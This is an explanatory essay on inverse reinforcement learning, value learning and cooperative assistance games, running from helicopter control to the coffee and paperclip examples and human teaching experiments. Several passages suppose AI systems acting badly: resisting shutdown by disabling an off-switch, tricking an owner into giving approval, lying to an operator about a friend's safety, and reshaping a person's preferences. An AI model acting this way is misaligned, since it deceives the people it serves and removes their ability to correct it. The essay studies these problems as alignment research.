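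The controller held each command for a twentieth of a second, during which the spinning helicopter turned 16 degrees, so a push that started in the right direction was 16 degrees off by the end. To correct for this, the team rotated each command 8 degrees, half the turn, against the spin, which made its direction right on average.

The path of the rotor carried over from the pilot's flip to the chaos maneuver, and the controller computed the stick movements needed to follow it. Copying the pilot's stick movements from the flip would not have worked, because when the helicopter is spinning, the same stick movement tilts it in a different direction at every moment.

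### The same helicopter and the same manoeuvre

The assumption that expert and learner are interchangeable was almost literally true here. The computer sent its commands through a port on the pilot's own transmitter. Instructors normally use this port to train beginners. While the safety pilot held down a switch, the transmitter sent the computer's commands instead of his. The helicopter received essentially the same signals as if the computer had been moving his sticks, so any manoeuvre he could fly with this helicopter was also physically possible under computer control.

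The pilot and the control program also had the same goal. What makes a flip good doesn't depend on who is flying, so the path the pilot intended to fly was a suitable target for the program.

The reward scored the helicopter's position, speed and orientation, and the movements of its controls, but not the pilot's own welfare. The pilot might enjoy showing off to a crowd or find the chaos manoeuvre exhausting, but the controller can ignore these feelings and fly just as well. He also stood on the ground throughout and could judge the result as an expert, unlike a driver who becomes a passenger and has to live with the way the car drives.

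Even so, the team didn't always want an exact copy. When a helicopter's engine fails, a pilot can land by auto-rotation, in which air rushing up through the rotor keeps it turning. Just above the ground, the pilot pulls the nose up to slow down, a maneuver called a flare, and then uses the energy left in the rotor to land gently. Abbeel and colleagues split auto-rotation into a glide, a flare and a landing. They used glide speeds typical of their pilot's demonstrations, and for the flare they used a slowed-down version of his best demonstration.

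They did so because the pilot and the computer were good at sensing different things. The pilot was better at judging the helicopter's height, so he preferred to come in fast and turn that speed into rotor speed at exactly the right moment. The computer measured rotor speed more accurately and could hold it steady on the way down, so it needed less forward speed in reserve. The goal in both cases was to land without damage, but the safest way to do it was different for each. With the slower flare, the computer landed the helicopter 25 times without damaging it.

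## What goes wrong when a robot copies the reward of the person it should help?

The helicopter's controller took over the pilot's sticks, so it could use the pilot's idea of a good flip as its own. A household robot works alongside its owner. If it infers her reward and pursues it as its own, it may compete with her for the same things, such as her breakfast. Four researchers, two of whom had helped to develop the methods they were criticising, made this objection in 2016 and thought the flaw was easy to fix. Their fix stops the robot from competing with her, but the robot still has to learn the right reward, in the right terms, for the right person.

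### How IRL entered value learning

Value learning means having a machine learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed objective. The idea originated outside IRL. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that starts with many candidate utility functions and treats its observations as evidence about which one is right. A utility function, like a reward function, scores outcomes.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed value learning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, describes an agent that assigns probabilities to what the world is like and to which values are correct in each possible world. It then takes the action a with the highest expected value:

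Σ_w P(w | a) · Σ_U P(U | w) · U(w)

Here w is a possible world, U is a candidate utility function, and each P is a probability. The notes contrast this agent, a value learner, with a reinforcement learner. Suppose an owner says "friendly" whenever she approves of what the machine does. A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible, tricking her if necessary. A value learner treats the word as a clue to something else, so tricking her into saying it would only make the clue less useful. The notes compare the value learner to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. They mention IRL only as a related topic.

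Stuart Russell was among those who connected IRL with value learning. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) traces his thinking to an epiphany in Paris in 2014. In an online comment that November, he called for AI that is provably aligned with human values, without mentioning IRL. His later essay for Edge suggests IRL as one possible approach. In its examples, a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, and a robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable in all circumstances. Russell adds that the robot "is not learning to desire coffee or tea" but to play its part in a decision problem with several agents, so that human values are satisfied as far as possible.

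In *The Value Learning Problem*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Soares (2015) treats IRL as one way to build a system that does what its operators mean. He describes it as an attempt to identify and maximise the reward of "some other agent". In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) also propose IRL as a line of research.

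So Russell and Soares both had in mind a machine that works for somebody else, but looser versions of the proposal did not make this clear. The blog post *AI Ethics* presents the case for IRL by describing a robot that watches people act, infers a reward that explains their actions, and behaves better the more it sees. That description doesn't settle whether a robot that has watched people drink coffee should bring them some or get some for itself.

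### The last cup of coffee

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) criticised this looser version. Abbeel and Russell had each developed earlier IRL methods with Ng.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the problem with coffee. People's behaviour, especially in the morning, often shows that they want coffee. A robot can learn this by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The robot "wants" coffee, in this sense, if its reward is higher when it has some. It will then plan to get coffee for itself, even if it has no feelings.

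Suppose the owner is called Anna, and there is one cup left. One feature, φ_A, is 1 if Anna has the coffee and 0 otherwise. Another, φ_R, is 1 if the robot has it. Anna's own reward is φ_A. The robot can take over that reward in two ways:

| The reward the robot pursues | Its score if Anna gets the cup | Its score if the robot gets the cup | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna has coffee" (φ_A) | 1 | 0 | Hands her the cup |
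| "I have coffee", with the robot as "I" (φ_R) | 0 | 1 | Keeps the cup |

The robot keeps the cup even though it has correctly learned that Anna wants coffee and knows that she will go without. More observation would not help, because the more accurately the robot learns how much she wants coffee, the more accurately it copies a desire that conflicts with hers. For this robot, a better estimate of the reward does not lead to better behaviour, contrary to the promise in the blog post.

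A test in a well-stocked kitchen might not reveal the problem. If there are two cups of coffee, the robot takes one and Anna gets the other. The robot has wasted a cup, but an observer might conclude that it shares her tastes and is otherwise harmless. The robot's reward conflicts directly with hers only when there isn't enough coffee for both.

### Where the "I" comes from

A designer can build the robot that keeps the cup without ever deciding that the robot should have its own coffee. Whether this happens depends on how the designer describes the situation.

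A learner can adopt Anna's reward unchanged and still serve her if its features name Anna and the robot separately, as φ_A and φ_R do. IRL then looks for weights w_A and w_R. Every morning Anna could give her coffee to the robot, but she drinks it herself. If she is acting optimally, w_A must be at least as large as w_R. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) both meet this condition, and with either pair the robot hands over the last cup. The weights (1, 1) also meet it and would make the robot indifferent about who gets the cup, but no weights that meet it make the robot prefer to keep the cup.

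Now suppose there is a single feature, equal to 1 when whoever is acting has coffee. In the recordings Anna is acting, so the feature is 1 whenever she succeeds, and the learner gives it a positive weight. When the robot acts, the weight and formula stay the same, but the feature is now 1 when the robot has coffee. This could easily happen if the recordings came from a camera on Anna's head and the robot used its own camera, because in both cases the feature might be "there is a cup in the hand at the bottom of the picture".

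Abbeel and Ng's highway features were of this second kind, since they described the driver's own car and its surroundings. This caused no trouble because the learner took over driving after the expert finished. "The car I am driving is in the right lane" and "the expert's car is in the right lane" described the same car in the same simulator, so the two readings were equivalent.

The two readings lead to different behavior when the expert and the robot drive at the same time. Suppose Anna and a robot are driving side by side, and the right lane has room for one more car. If the robot has learned a reward for having its own car in the right lane, it takes the gap. If it has learned a reward for having Anna's car there, it slows down and lets her in. Recordings of Anna driving alone would fit both rewards equally well, no matter how many there were. The 2004 experiments couldn't have revealed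 the difference, because they never put the expert and the learner on the road together.

### Shared aims and competing aims

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. "Anna should have coffee" is an agent-neutral aim. If Anna, her husband and the robot all hold it, they are all trying to bring about the same thing. "I should have coffee" is agent-relative, because what it requires depends on who holds it.

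People who share an agent-relative aim may end up fighting. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant mentions a promise attributed to King Francis I of France, who said that he wanted the same thing as his "brother" Charles V, the Holy Roman Emperor. Each wanted Milan for himself. Similarly, a robot that copies Anna's reward "I have coffee" would try to get coffee for itself, not for her.

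An agent-neutral aim need not be impartial. A robot that gives weight to Anna getting her coffee, and none to her husband getting his, has an aim that anyone could share, even if it is unfair to him.

Copying an agent-relative aim can cause problems other than competition. If Anna wants her children to be fed and the robot adopts the aim "my children are fed", it has nothing to do, because it has no children. If she wants to keep her promises, the robot may keep its own and do nothing about hers. These robots are useless to Anna but don't get in her way. Copying her desire to stay alive is more serious. A learner could infer that desire from seeing her look both ways before crossing the road. If the robot then adopts the aim "I stay alive", instead of trying to keep Anna alive, it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

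Putting Anna's name in place of "I" solves the coffee problem, but some of her aims are about what she does herself. Suppose she enjoys doing the crossword. A robot with the aim "the crossword is finished" would fill it in before she could. The aim has to be "Anna finishes the crossword", and perhaps "without being told the answers". The 2004 reward could not express this, because it depended only on the state of the world.

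### Making the person's reward the robot's objective

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the coffee flaw "obvious" and "easily fixed". The robot should always aim to maximise the human's reward, serving that reward instead of adopting it as its own. It gets better at this as it learns what the reward is.

They turn this into a formal model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which researchers also call an assistance game. It starts from the MDP and makes these changes:

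- There are two players, a human H and a robot R. Both choose an action at every step, and the next state depends on both actions.
- The reward depends on a parameter θ (theta), which stands for what the human wants. It is fixed at the start. The human knows it, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.
- At each step, both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

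In the coffee example, θ could represent which drink Anna likes. The robot's reward goes up when she gets that drink, so the robot gains nothing by drinking it. Both players have the same payoff, which makes the robot's aim agent-neutral in Parfit's sense. The formula also treats the human's action and the robot's as separate inputs, so the reward can be higher when Anna fills in the crossword than when the robot does.

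The robot also has a reason to find out what Anna wants. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance to her wanting coffee and a 30% chance to tea. The right drink scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and interrupting her to ask subtracts 0.1. If the robot just brings coffee, its expected score is 0.7. If it asks, it is certain to score 0.9. It should therefore ask unless it is already at least 90% sure which drink she wants. A robot with the fixed objective "Anna wants coffee" would not ask, because it would expect to score 1 by bringing coffee straight away.

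Copying the person's reward would be a bad design because it would recreate a problem that employers have with employees. Economists study how an employer can give an employee incentives to pursue the employer's interests, which is difficult partly because the employee has desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this difficulty doesn't arise with machines. If designers could write down the correct reward, they could program it in, so misalignment comes entirely from the machine not knowing what the person wants. A robot that copied Anna's desire for coffee would have an interest of its own, and Anna would have to bargain with it or supervise it.

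Russell's talks present the same design. In his slides, Russell (2017) gives three principles: the robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. A project summary from the Future of Life Institute describes a planned cooperative extension of IRL that allows humans and machines to have different possible actions.

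In another set of slides, Russell applies the idea to the off-switch. A robot with a definite objective has an incentive to disable its off-switch, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off, but a robot that is uncertain about the human's objective has a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose the robot is about to bring Anna a third cup of coffee. It believes there is a 60% chance that the coffee is worth 1 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −2, because it would keep her awake. Bringing the cup regardless is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Anna can switch the robot off, and does so exactly when the coffee would be bad for her, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. So the robot does best to start on the coffee and leave the switch within her reach. The argument depends on Anna knowing what is good for her. If she often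 switched the robot off by mistake, it would have less reason to let her use the switch.

### How serious was the flaw?

The coffee objection is a weak criticism of what Russell and Soares had proposed. Russell had already ruled out a robot that desires coffee in the same passage that suggested IRL, and Soares described a system that works for another agent. Helpful robots were not new either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a model by Fern and colleagues in which a machine helps a person whose goal it can't see, although that model treats the person as part of the environment, not a second player. NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper, has published comments from four reviewers, none of whom disputed the objection. One wanted experiments with real data before believing that the paper's model was useful in practice, and another found it unclear what kind of cooperation the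 model involved.

The objection matters more as a warning about borrowing from apprenticeship learning. A robotics engineer who had read only the 2004 paper would know a procedure that gives the learner the expert's reward and works well, but wouldn't learn from the paper's mathematics to stop using it when the expert is still present. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' other objection, that people who simply do a task well may be poor teachers, still applies after the fix and is harder to answer.

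The fix is also easy only if somebody can write the robot's objective. Soares notes that people know sex evolved to produce children and still use contraceptives, because understanding that purpose doesn't make them adopt it. Similarly, a machine may work out what its owner wants without being built to pursue it. If a household robot has a separate planning program, an engineer can set that program to maximise Anna's reward. But a system that learned its behaviour by imitating people, such as a language model, has no line of code where an engineer could make that change.

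### A reward in the wrong terms

Suppose an engineer has made the fix, so that the robot reliably tries to maximise Anna's reward. It still has to work out what that reward is, and several descriptions may fit her mornings equally well. She may like the taste of coffee, need the caffeine, or want ten minutes in the kitchen with her husband. All three concern Anna, so none makes the robot compete with her. But if the coffee runs out, the robot would offer decaf in the first case, offer a caffeine tablet in the second, and leave the couple alone in the third. If it has considered only taste and caffeine, it may ask her which she prefers and still miss what she wants.

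A reward can also leave something out. Soares quotes Russell's 2014 warning that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. A robot that has seen Anna only in the morning might learn that coffee is good and never learn about sleep. Even if it were trying to benefit her, it would then keep bringing her coffee until midnight, because its reward doesn't include sleep. Uncertainty about the reward helps only if the robot considers rewards that do include it.

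Soares hopes a machine will identify which questions its evidence leaves open and ask its operators about them. He expects this to be hard to do well. He imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether brains matter until long after the programmers have lost interest. A person can easily tell which of these matters, but the machine's data may contain nothing to indicate it.

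An agent can answer some of these questions by working on varied tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh study an agent that performs a series of tasks for a person. They split the reward into a part for the current task and a part for what the person cares about in every task, such as staying healthy, solvent and within the law. If the person specifies only the task of parking, for example, a car might park perfectly but block in the cars next to it.

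If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the lasting part quickly by binary search. In each task, it adds a known bonus or penalty to every state and sees whether the human still wants to be there. Each demonstration halves the range in which a state's unknown reward could lie. If that range starts as −1 to 1, seven demonstrations bring the estimates for all states at once within 1/128, or about 0.008, of their true values. The search can't detect a constant added to all the rewards, but that is all it misses, and such a constant doesn't affect behaviour.

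Even so, the search only measures rewards for states that somebody has already described. If the list of states doesn't record whether Anna's husband is in the kitchen, the agent can't learn from any sequence of tasks that she values his company. The agent and the human also take turns at the same controls, with the same possible actions, and the agent makes a mistake when it does worse than the human would have done in its place. This keeps the 2004 assumption that the two are interchangeable. A helper sometimes needs a different standard. At the coffee machine, Anna would pour herself a cup and drink it, but the robot should pour the cup and take it to her.

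### Who is the person, and can the robot change her?

The fix also requires the robot to identify the person it is helping. A robot that pursues "I have coffee" needs to know only whether it has coffee, but one that pursues "Anna has coffee" has to represent Anna, recognise her in changing circumstances, and tell her apart from a photograph or a visitor.

Soares describes a deeper version of this recognition problem. He imagines programmers who train a machine to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then develops a better theory of physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If nothing in the new theory is labelled "carbon atom", the machine may find no diamond anywhere and become indifferent between nearly all outcomes. The same problem arises with a person. A machine may at first model its operator as a simple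 reward function, and later as a changing biological creature made of cells and atoms. Its objective has to keep referring to the same person, and Soares knew of no method that would guarantee this.

He also doubts that a person's observations are enough to define what she wants. In his example, an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. One machine takes the friend to safety. Another abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, uses what it saves to improve the operator's life, and tells her the friend is safe. If she believes it, her experience may be more pleasant with the second machine, but most people in her position would still prefer the friend to be safe. A machine that scores only the operator's experience would choose the lie, even though its reward is about her rather than itself.

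A robot might also make its task easier by changing what Anna wants. If a robot that is running out of coffee could talk her into preferring tap water, it could score well with very little effort. Soares notes that forbidding the robot to influence her wouldn't solve this, because every question it asks influences her a little. The assistance game avoids the problem by assuming that θ is fixed at the start, so nothing the robot does can change what the human wants. But Anna's tastes do change, and sometimes the robot will be partly responsible.

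Finally, the basic game has only one human. If Anna and her husband each buy a robot whose objective is "my owner has coffee", the two robots will compete for the last cup just as they would if each had the objective "I have coffee", because "my owner" is agent-relative in the same way as "I". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending the game to groups of people with competing objectives, but leave this for later work. That extension requires somebody to decide how much each person's coffee counts, which a robot can't learn by watching them all drink it.

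### Does helping beat copying in practice?

The 2016 paper tested its ideas on a two-step example and on small grids. Its main theoretical result reduces two-player games of this kind to a decision problem with a single decision-maker. That problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |S| is the number of states of the world and |Θ| is the number of things the human might want. A kitchen with 1,000 states and two possible drinks gives 2,000 hidden states, which is manageable. The result is less useful when a person could want any of an enormous number of things.

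Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, took on a much larger problem in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant helps a person build with blocks in the computer game Minecraft. It can't see what the person is trying to build, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, so no computer could list them, let alone compute an exact solution. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with planning. Its network is also trained to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, which lets the assistant plan even though it is unsure of the goal.

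The resulting assistant did better in the game than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested it with human participants, who needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful helper in a setting far too large to solve exactly.

The Minecraft experiment is weaker evidence about the coffee example because its goal is agent-neutral from the start, much like keeping a car in its lane. A finished house is the same house whoever placed the blocks, and the assistant has no use for a house of its own. A robot that confused "I" with "Anna" would therefore have had little opportunity to show it. The experiment does test whether a machine can help someone whose goal it has to work out along the way.

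## Is an expert at work the best teacher?

A robot built to serve Anna still has to learn what she wants, usually by watching her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also objected to this, because someone who is good at a job normally does it efficiently, and an efficient performance can be a poor lesson. They proved that in some situations a person does better by departing from expert behaviour, and found the same in simulations. Later experiments showed that people do behave differently when they teach, but a robot that relies on this can perform worse than one that doesn't.

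### Making coffee as if nobody were watching

Early IRL assumed that the person acts as well as possible for herself, as if no learner were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption demonstration by expert. Methods that allow for human error keep a weaker version of it. In the model that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi drivers, a driver sometimes takes a worse route, but never to show the learner something.

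Suppose Anna makes her coffee quickly every morning, from a full jar, and pours it as soon as it is ready. A robot could watch her for months without learning where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do with a pot that has stood on the heating plate too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that she show it these things and explain the steps. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making coffee under her guidance, even if the first cups are bad. None of this fits standard IRL, in which the learner only watches the person work.

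### A lesson followed by a job

To compare working with teaching, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated apprenticeship as a special case of their assistance game, in which a person and a robot are both scored by the person's reward. The game starts with a learning phase, in which the two take turns acting and the robot can learn about θ, which stands for what the person wants. In the deployment phase that follows, the robot acts alone. Rewards from both phases count, so the person has a reason to care about what the robot learns.

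The deployment phase is easier to analyse because the robot will get no more evidence about θ. A plan's expected total reward is therefore its total under the average of the rewards that the robot still considers possible, so the robot's best policy is to act as if that average were the true reward.

Suppose that in the learning phase the person ignores the robot and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The robot's best response is to use standard IRL to work out which rewards would make her actions optimal, then average those rewards and plan for the average. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about office supplies to prove that ignoring the robot isn't always the person's best response to IRL.

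### Paperclips and staples

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If the robot assumes demonstration by expert and sees a person make two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5. The remaining values of θ average 0.25, so the robot expects a reward of 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 from making 90 staples and 50 from making 50 of each kind. It therefore makes 90 staples. A person acting for immediate reward makes one of each only if she values both kinds equally, so a robot that sees this concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

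Suppose that θ is really 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples:

| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 | 90 staples | 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 0.49 + 0.51 = 1 | 50 of each | 50 × 0.49 + 50 × 0.51 = 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 from the robot's choice. Making two staples would have honestly shown what she prefers. But the robot can't tell a slight preference from a strong one, and because hers is slight, she is better off if it treats her as indifferent.

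By the same calculation, this is worthwhile when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). If she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, for a total value of 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, the total is 1 + 50 = 51. The totals are equal at θ = 41/92, and by symmetry two paperclips become the better choice above 51/92. In the optimal equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, she therefore makes one of each throughout this range. A robot that knows this will infer from one of each that θ lies in the range, rather than that it is exactly 0.5, but the average is still 0.5, so the robot makes the same choice.

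The benefit is small on average. If every θ is equally likely, a person who ignores the robot gets an average total of 69, and teaching adds about 0.27. The theorem shows only that such games exist, not that the gain is usually large.

The example also depends on the robot having different abilities from the person. She makes two items whether or not she mixes products, but the robot makes 100 if it mixes and 90 if it doesn't. If it could make only 45 of each by mixing, mixing would never beat making the better single product, and the robot would do best to make more of whatever she preferred to make. She would then have no reason to teach. When the learner and the expert face the same trade-off between products, the learner can learn enough by watching the expert work.

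### A tour of the map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared expert and instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task. In the learning phase, the demonstrator steers a robot around a grid, starting from the middle. In the deployment phase, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward is a weighted sum of features, each strongest at a known point on the map and fading with distance.

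In their illustration, the expert goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where that square is but little else. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas of high reward, and the robot infers a much better map of the rewards. This matters because the robot may start far from the best square and close to another good one.

The instructive demonstrations came from a formula. As in the 2004 algorithm, the robot tries to match the demonstrator's feature totals, so the lesson should have totals that are worth matching. The formula picks the route τ that maximises

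φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the route, and φ_θ is the list the robot would expect from someone with reward weights θ. The first term is the reward the demonstrator collects. The second penalizes misleading totals, with weight η. When η = 0, the demonstrator gives an ordinary expert demonstration.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 sets of reward weights at random for each version of the task, one with 3 features and one with 10, and tried both kinds of demonstration on each set. The robot used Ziebart and colleagues' form of IRL. They measured three things:

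- how much reward the robot lost by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one
- how far the routes that the inferred reward makes likely differed from those that the true reward makes likely
- the distance between the inferred and true rewards themselves

Instructive demonstrations beat expert ones on all three measures, with either number of features (p < 0.0001). On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this to mean that 3 features are easier to teach.

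But the demonstrators were simulated. The instructive one had the exact reward weights and a formula designed around how the robot learns. A real person has neither, and if she could write the weights down, she could give them to the robot directly. The experiment shows how much good teaching could help, but it doesn't test whether people can teach that way.

A follow-up study varied how competent the robot expected its teacher to be. The robot lost the least reward when it expected the teacher to be good but imperfect. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected perfection, the teacher could not show which reward was hers, because many different rewards led to the same best route.

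### Do people teach like this?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would give robots demonstrations designed for fast learning. Ho, Littman and colleagues found that people do something similar for one another (*Showing versus Doing*, 2016). They asked 60 people to cross a grid to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty. The participants knew which colours were safe. Some played only for their own points. Others also earned the points that another person, after watching them, would score on a different grid.

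The participants who played only for themselves took efficient routes. Those who were teaching went through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and stepped back and forth between colours. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm. It recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' routes, even though it does not account for teaching.

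These participants gave up very little by teaching. Extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them points, and the two groups won about the same number of points. So the experiment doesn't show that people would accept a loss to teach, as the person with the staples has to.

Research on the ultimatum game suggests that people change their behaviour when they know they are training an AI. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. These participants changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether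 or not they could benefit from the training themselves. In another paper on the game, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, the same researchers report that people gave up reward to do this.

The new behaviour also continued after the training ended. Treiman and colleagues later invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before still played as if they were training it. This makes it harder to get the demonstrations that early IRL assumed, because someone who has taught a machine may keep teaching even when she believes nothing is learning from her.

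But these participants may not have been calculating what to teach. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the AI's role, so that it learned to respond to proposals. Some participants knew that they would make proposals to this AI in a later session. They would have earned the most money by accepting unfair offers, which would have paid them immediately and taught the AI to accept unfair offers from them later. Across three experiments, they rejected unfair offers instead. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. The results are evidence against a model in which people work out the most profitable lesson, but not necessarily against the assistance game. A participant who cares about fairness as well as money may maximize her own reward by rejecting an unfair offer.

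People also want to teach in ways other than demonstration. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot was learning to clean a room without hitting the furniture, and the other to push a box of medication across a table. After each video, participants described how they would help the robot learn the task better. In their 204 answers, they proposed demonstrations, praise or penalties, corrections to a particular movement, and information such as a map of the room. Some preferred to hold back and let the robot continue.

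These answers resemble the lesson that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined for the coffee machine, and most of them fall outside standard IRL. However, the participants only watched videos and said what they would do. They might teach differently if they had to correct a robot for an hour.

### When the robot misjudges the lesson

If people sometimes teach and sometimes just work, the robot has to decide how to interpret what it sees. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows why this matters with the example of a robot that watches a person walk through a park and has to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. If it isn't, she always takes the pavement. If it is, she is equally likely to take the pavement or the grass when she is just walking, but when she is teaching she takes the grass to show the robot that she can.

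Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the grass is acceptable, and then sees her take the pavement. If it assumes that she is just walking, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

If the robot assumes that she is teaching, the chance falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. If she was teaching, a robot that assumed she was just walking reaches the right conclusion with too little confidence. A robot that assumed she was teaching when she was just walking becomes certain of something she never meant to tell it, and it has no reason to ask.

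Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where human and robot share the same payoff, mistaking work for a lesson does at least as much harm as the reverse. Let U(human, robot) be the shared payoff. Then

U(teaches, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaches, expects work) ≥ U(works, expects work) ≥ U(works, expects teaching)

The first inequality holds because a robot that expects teaching responds as well as possible to a person who teaches. The second holds because teaching is defined as behaviour that does at least as well as ordinary work when the robot expects ordinary work. The third holds because a robot that expects ordinary work responds as well as possible to a person who works that way. So a robot that always expects ordinary work is the safer choice if nobody knows how people will behave.

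They then tested both kinds of robot on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. Because of the proof, they expected the robot that assumes teaching to do better with the participants who were trying to teach. It did slightly worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that not everyone told to teach does so. Only 70% of these participants fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of somebody just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the robot that assumed teaching would still have been ahead. The real participants must have differed from the model in other ways too.

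Milli and Dragan gave the robot a model of people that mixed teaching and ordinary work. This model predicted the participants' moves much better, but the robot was no better at inferring the reward. A model can predict better overall by getting common moves right and still be wrong about the few moves that distinguish one reward from another.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason for a robot to expect a person to teach it. In their simulated kitchen, a person and a robot cook together, but only the person knows the recipe. A sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, while soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich and starts with bread, the robot can't tell which dish she is making. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes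 if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. When she does nothing, the robot infers that she wants a sandwich, because she would have started on the tomatoes for soup. This way, the pair made the right dish every time, while standard IRL failed in up to half of cases.

The pause only works if both of them understand it. Malik and colleagues also used a game with four recipes to simulate people who did not always choose the best action or did not teach. When the simulated person taught, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if she made mistakes. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she otherwise acted optimally and about 40% if she also made mistakes.

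Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected teaching and one that used standard IRL. Overall, the robot that expected teaching had only a marginal advantage (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five possible recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. These results seem to support expecting teaching more than Milli and Dragan's do, but the participants knew which robot was the "student", so that robot was less likely to mistake ordinary work for teaching. Ten of the 12 also had a technical background, and each had to plan only two moves. Many said they behaved much the same with both robots, including one who had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

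## Can a learner that copies an expert do better than the expert?

A robot that learns from a person, whether she is working or teaching, usually takes her performance as the standard to reach. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee, for example, is that the learner will fall at most ε short of the expert. Syed and Schapire point out that the guarantee also works in the other direction, so the learner can't do much better than the expert either.

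Matching the expert's performance is good enough when the expert is a skilled helicopter pilot whose flights have only small flaws, but it is a poor standard when the person's choices contain serious mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. The features used to represent the reward also always miss something the expert cared about.

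A learner can do better than the expert it copies, but this is only guaranteed if the learner has information that the expert's behaviour doesn't contain. On a simulated highway, a designer can provide that information by stating whether each feature is good or bad. Nobody has found an equally simple way to provide it when the learner has to work out what people want from their lives.

### A gain whatever the weights

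Syed and Schapire's method of 2007 assumes that the designer knows the sign of every feature, so that more of it is never worse. A bad thing enters as its absence, such as "no collision". The weights are then zero or positive, and they add up to 1. The learner still doesn't know the weights, so it looks for the policy whose smallest possible advantage over the expert is as large as it can be:

v\* = max over ψ of the smallest w·μ(ψ) − w·μ\_E

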